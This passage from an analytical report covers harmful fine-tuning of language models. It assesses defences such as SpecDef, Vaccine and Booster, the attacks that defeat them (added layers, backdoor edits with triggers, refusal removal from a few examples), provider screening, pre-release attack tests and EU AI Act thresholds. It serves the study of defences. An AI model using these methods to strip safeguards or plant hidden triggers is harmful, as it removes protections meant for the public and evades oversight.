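This works because multiplying by a million is the same as multiplying by 1,000 twice, by 100 three times or by 10 six times. The opponent's model grows in proportion to *k*, while the largest factor falls to the *k*-th root of the original. If the defender raises the original factor from a million to a trillion, the opponent needs only about twice as many layers to bring the largest factor back down to 10.

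Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of a 360-million-parameter model that had previously stopped refusing within 10 training steps. To retrain the protected model, an attacker had to make it about four times as large when the multiplier was 100,000, six times when it was one million and ten times when it was ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 GB to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

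The added size could matter for large models. A tenfold increase would raise the memory needed for LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model from 142 GB to about 1,400 GB, or from two 80 GB GPUs to eighteen. That might deter a hobbyist, but it would not deter a company or a government. The opponent may not even need this much memory. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognises the added layers could merge them with their neighbours, and they did not try to hide the layers.

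The theorem applies to any defence that works by making training converge slowly, which may include several hardening methods that their developers explain differently. It doesn't rule out defences that keep knowledge out of a model, because an attacker then has to supply the missing information as well as train quickly. For stronger guarantees, Rosati and colleagues suggest security tools outside the weights, such as encryption and hardware that checks what software is running on it.

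### Attacks from another stage

Someone who holds the weights can also edit them directly, without training. Li and colleagues tested whether defences against harmful fine-tuning also help against such edits. They used an editing method that installs a backdoor, so that a trigger in the input makes the model mislabel a film review or news article.

RepNoise reduced the attack's success on film reviews but not on news. Vaccine reduced its success for some combinations of model and task and considerably increased it for others. On news articles with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Vaccine cut the attack's success rate from 40.0% to 9.5%, but it also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary articles from an already low 32.3% to 12.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that Vaccine may change the weights in a way that sometimes makes the editing calculation work better.

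Repairs after fine-tuning were just as unpredictable. Li and colleagues gave several models a backdoor by training them to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, then trained them again on 50 refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in a safety-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but rose from 82% to 88% in a safety-trained Llama. That rise amounts to only three of the 50 test requests, so the extra training probably had no effect on the safety-trained Llama. It clearly harmed the base version of the same model, which had answered 10% of harmful requests without the trigger and afterwards answered all of them.

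In five sets of experiments, Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning. Defences from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and the outcome depended on the model's architecture and on whether it had received safety training. The models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. Even so, a developer can't assume that a defence tested against fine-tuning will protect against other ways of changing a model.

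### Determined opponents and accidents

Most of these tests measure the worst an opponent can do. Qi and colleagues distinguish this from the average case, in which an ordinary user unintentionally weakens a model's refusals. An ordinary user doesn't repeat the training until the refusals disappear, search through 40 settings or continue long after the model has learned its task. A defence that fails against a determined opponent could therefore still prevent accidental weakening.

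Hossain and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They designed a weaker LoRA attack with short training runs and only 2% harmful examples. Its training data resembles a customer's dataset with a little contamination. They then tuned Booster and a version of TAR against this attack. Tuned Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Tuned TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the safety-trained Llama. These gains don't depend on one version of the attack, because the researchers searched for new attack settings after tuning the defences. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, all these models still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82. Freezing layers had similarly given good protection against five harmful examples but little against 25.

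There is less evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data. After such fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B had an average harmfulness of 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. Both figures come from the most harmful of 40 settings, so a typical user would probably see less harm in either case. RepNoise lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, but other researchers had designed or selected those examples to weaken refusals, so they don't represent accidental damage well. SpecDef prevents accidental damage by blocking all fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to release weights. Rosati and colleagues leave methods that block only certain kinds of training to later work.

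The benefit of preventing accidents also has to outweigh the harm to the model's performance, because hardening affects everyone who uses the model, including those who never fine-tune it. On the safety-trained Llama 3 8B, Booster lowered accuracy on the knowledge test by 14 percentage points with its default settings and by 8 with tuned settings. A user who wants to keep a model's refusals can instead add safety examples to the training data, or test the fine-tuned model and repair it, without making the original model worse for anyone else.

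## What fine-tuning services, open-weight developers and regulators do

Companies that sell fine-tuning mostly say they use simple safeguards, checking the training data beforehand and the fine-tuned model afterwards. Developers of open-weight models can't make these checks once a model is public, so some now fine-tune their own models for harm before release to see what an attacker could make them do. European rules on general-purpose models exempt nearly everyone who fine-tunes one from the duties of a provider.

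### Hosted services

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023 to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped taking jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Other existing customers can train GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every version that customers have fine-tuned from them. OpenAI gives no reason in its timeline.

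Until then, OpenAI tests every finished model. Its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists 13 categories of harm, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many of a model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The guide doesn't say how many failures lead to a block.

Testing the finished model's answers should reveal the damage done by the ten examples used in 2023, which data screening could not catch because they merely encouraged obedience. Such tests are needed because the guide still allows datasets of ten examples. They are much less effective against backdoors, which can stay hidden during evaluation, as *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out. The backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo of 2023 rarely misbehaved without its trigger, and whether such a model would pass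 today depends on the unpublished thresholds.

OpenAI's checks also stop some customers who seem to have done nothing wrong. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer describes a training file that OpenAI rejected as unsafe although its public moderation tool had passed almost every example. Another customer, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, but the new model failed tests that the old one had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. A few complaints can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that customers can't be sure of passing.

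Microsoft sells fine-tuning of some of the same models on its Azure cloud and has offered tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini there. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* was promoting the service in April 2026. According to documentation from March 2025, Microsoft screens the training data, fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the resulting model before the customer can deploy it. A customer can pause a job and use the partly trained model, but only after Microsoft has run a safety evaluation on that version too, so pausing doesn't let the customer avoid testing.

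Screening causes problems for people who need harmful text for a good purpose. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft's data check had stopped a job to train a classifier because some examples were violent. The organisation had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not cover the training data.

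Google and Amazon have also sold fine-tuning on their cloud platforms, under their own terms. Thinking Machines Lab instead offers Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models with LoRA. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Tinker became generally available in December 2025 and added Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to monitor what customers do but don't require it to. The company can immediately suspend a customer who breaks its acceptable use policy. However, the terms also let customers download the weights of certain open models they have tuned, and suspending an account doesn't remove their copies. Anyone with enough hardware could train the same open models elsewhere, but customers of Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, don't need their own GPUs. Inkling, the company's open-weight model, needs at least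 2 TB of GPU memory at 16 bits per weight, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary access and open weights, since the provider can monitor how people use a model and can withdraw it. The argument no longer holds once customers download the weights.

### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

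OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is still the most thorough public test of this kind. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with the company's own reinforcement learning software.

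OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning of the settings the model kept its general abilities. This was the easier step, and others soon repeated it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. OpenAI's researchers also tried to make the model better at dangerous work by training one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

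The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and trailed it on the other three. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests designed by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.

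Training on hacking puzzles raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. It had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

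The comparison with other open models was cautious because the researchers gave only gpt-oss the special training. With the same training, the other models may have proved more capable, and the added risk from gpt-oss may therefore be smaller than it appeared. The estimate of gpt-oss's maximum capability is less certain, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Halving several biology datasets before pre-training seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction.

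The finding that fine-tuning couldn't turn one 2025 model into a capable hacker doesn't carry over to open models built since. OpenAI will retire o3 on 11 December 2026, and Thinking Machines cites a much stronger model from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities.

Thinking Machines ran a similar but narrower test before it released Inkling (in July 2026) and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons knowledge and hacking. The company reports that the variants gave no new help with such tasks and stayed comparable to existing open-weight models. As described, the training removed refusals but didn't try to teach dangerous skills, so this was a less demanding test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines also gives no scores for the variants, so its conclusion is hard to check.

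Meta left the step out for CWM, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is reasonable for teaching a model new skills, which takes suitable data and some expertise, but it is a poor argument about refusals. A person with no expertise can download a version of the model from which someone else has already removed them.

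The omission may not have changed Meta's conclusion. Refusals were rare in its chemical and biological tests, so removing them would probably have raised the scores only slightly. In hacking tests, however, models sometimes described a solution in general terms instead of carrying it out. Meta accepts that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning, and plans to include it in later reports. It released CWM because the unmodified model did no better than others already available. CWM solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, and three other open models solved between 7 and 11.

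All three developers relied heavily on this kind of comparison. It makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally capable one. It can fail over many releases, because each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI's researchers warn of this and say that developers must also consider absolute risk.

### Which published defences companies confirm using

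OpenAI and Microsoft confirm that they filter data and test finished models. None of the company documents discussed here reports the use of Safe LoRA, Lisa, Vaccine, TAR or any similar method, but a company could use one without announcing it. A provider that tests every finished model has less need for these methods because it can block an unsafe model, whatever made it unsafe.

OpenAI's researchers come closest to endorsing the proposed defences in the gpt-oss study. They write that if capabilities keep growing, safe releases will probably need new approaches, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. They cite TAR, Booster, Lisa, and the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues as examples, but do not say that any of these methods is ready.

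Thinking Machines says that refusals can't count as a durable safeguard for open weights. It advises developers who build on Inkling to add outside filters such as Llama Guard, but a malicious user can leave these out. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers modified versions of its models, which gives the company a legal claim against misuse but no technical means of preventing it.

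### The European threshold for modified models

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who fine-tunes another company's model also becomes a provider.

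In principle, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

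A LoRA run comes nowhere near this. Full training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and LoRA takes about four. If the original model has N parameters and trained on D tokens, a LoRA run on *d* tokens passes the threshold when

4Nd > ⅓ × 6ND, or d > D/2

The size of the model cancels out. The run would have to process half as many tokens as the whole of the original training. Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, and uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, which gives these estimates:

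| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | |
| One-third threshold, reached with LoRA | 22.5 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| LoRA on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 10 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 2.25 million |
| LoRA on 100 examples of 500 tokens, five passes | 250,000 | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 90 million |

The dataset in the last row is about the size of those that removed refusals in 2023. Such runs also fall below the fixed thresholds. Reaching those thresholds would cost roughly $15 million and $150,000 on A100s at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their top speed. The wealthy attacker in OpenAI's study could pass the lower threshold, but hardly anyone using LoRA would.

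The European Commission intended most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold for provider duties. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that even then they need to document only the modification. This spares the people who make many thousands of harmless adapters from paperwork, and documentation duties would do little to stop someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals. The guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so other laws against misuse still apply.

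But computation is a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects safety. A run that removes a model's refusals could reasonably count as a significant change in its systemic risk, even if it uses very little computation. The guidelines leave some room for that view. The one-third test is only indicative, the guidelines are not legally binding, and according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, they require a case-by-case judgement of what is significant. However, they do not single out the removal of safeguards.

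It is less clear who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. This is easy to defend for hosted fine-tuning, because the Commission says that control of the weights may help to decide who counts as the modifier, and a hosting provider keeps that control.

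The original provider of an open-weight model would be responsible for changes it can't see. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that a provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will alter systemic risk. This implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones, and low-cost removal of refusals is among the most foreseeable modifications. A developer of an open model with systemic risk therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to test the model before release by fine-tuning it for harm. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

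The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. In later answers, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission said that duties may depend on how extensive a modification is and who controls the resulting system. It also said that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the Act's compute threshold, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Raising the 10²⁵ figure would also raise the fixed threshold for modifying models with systemic risk, which would put a typical LoRA run even further below it.
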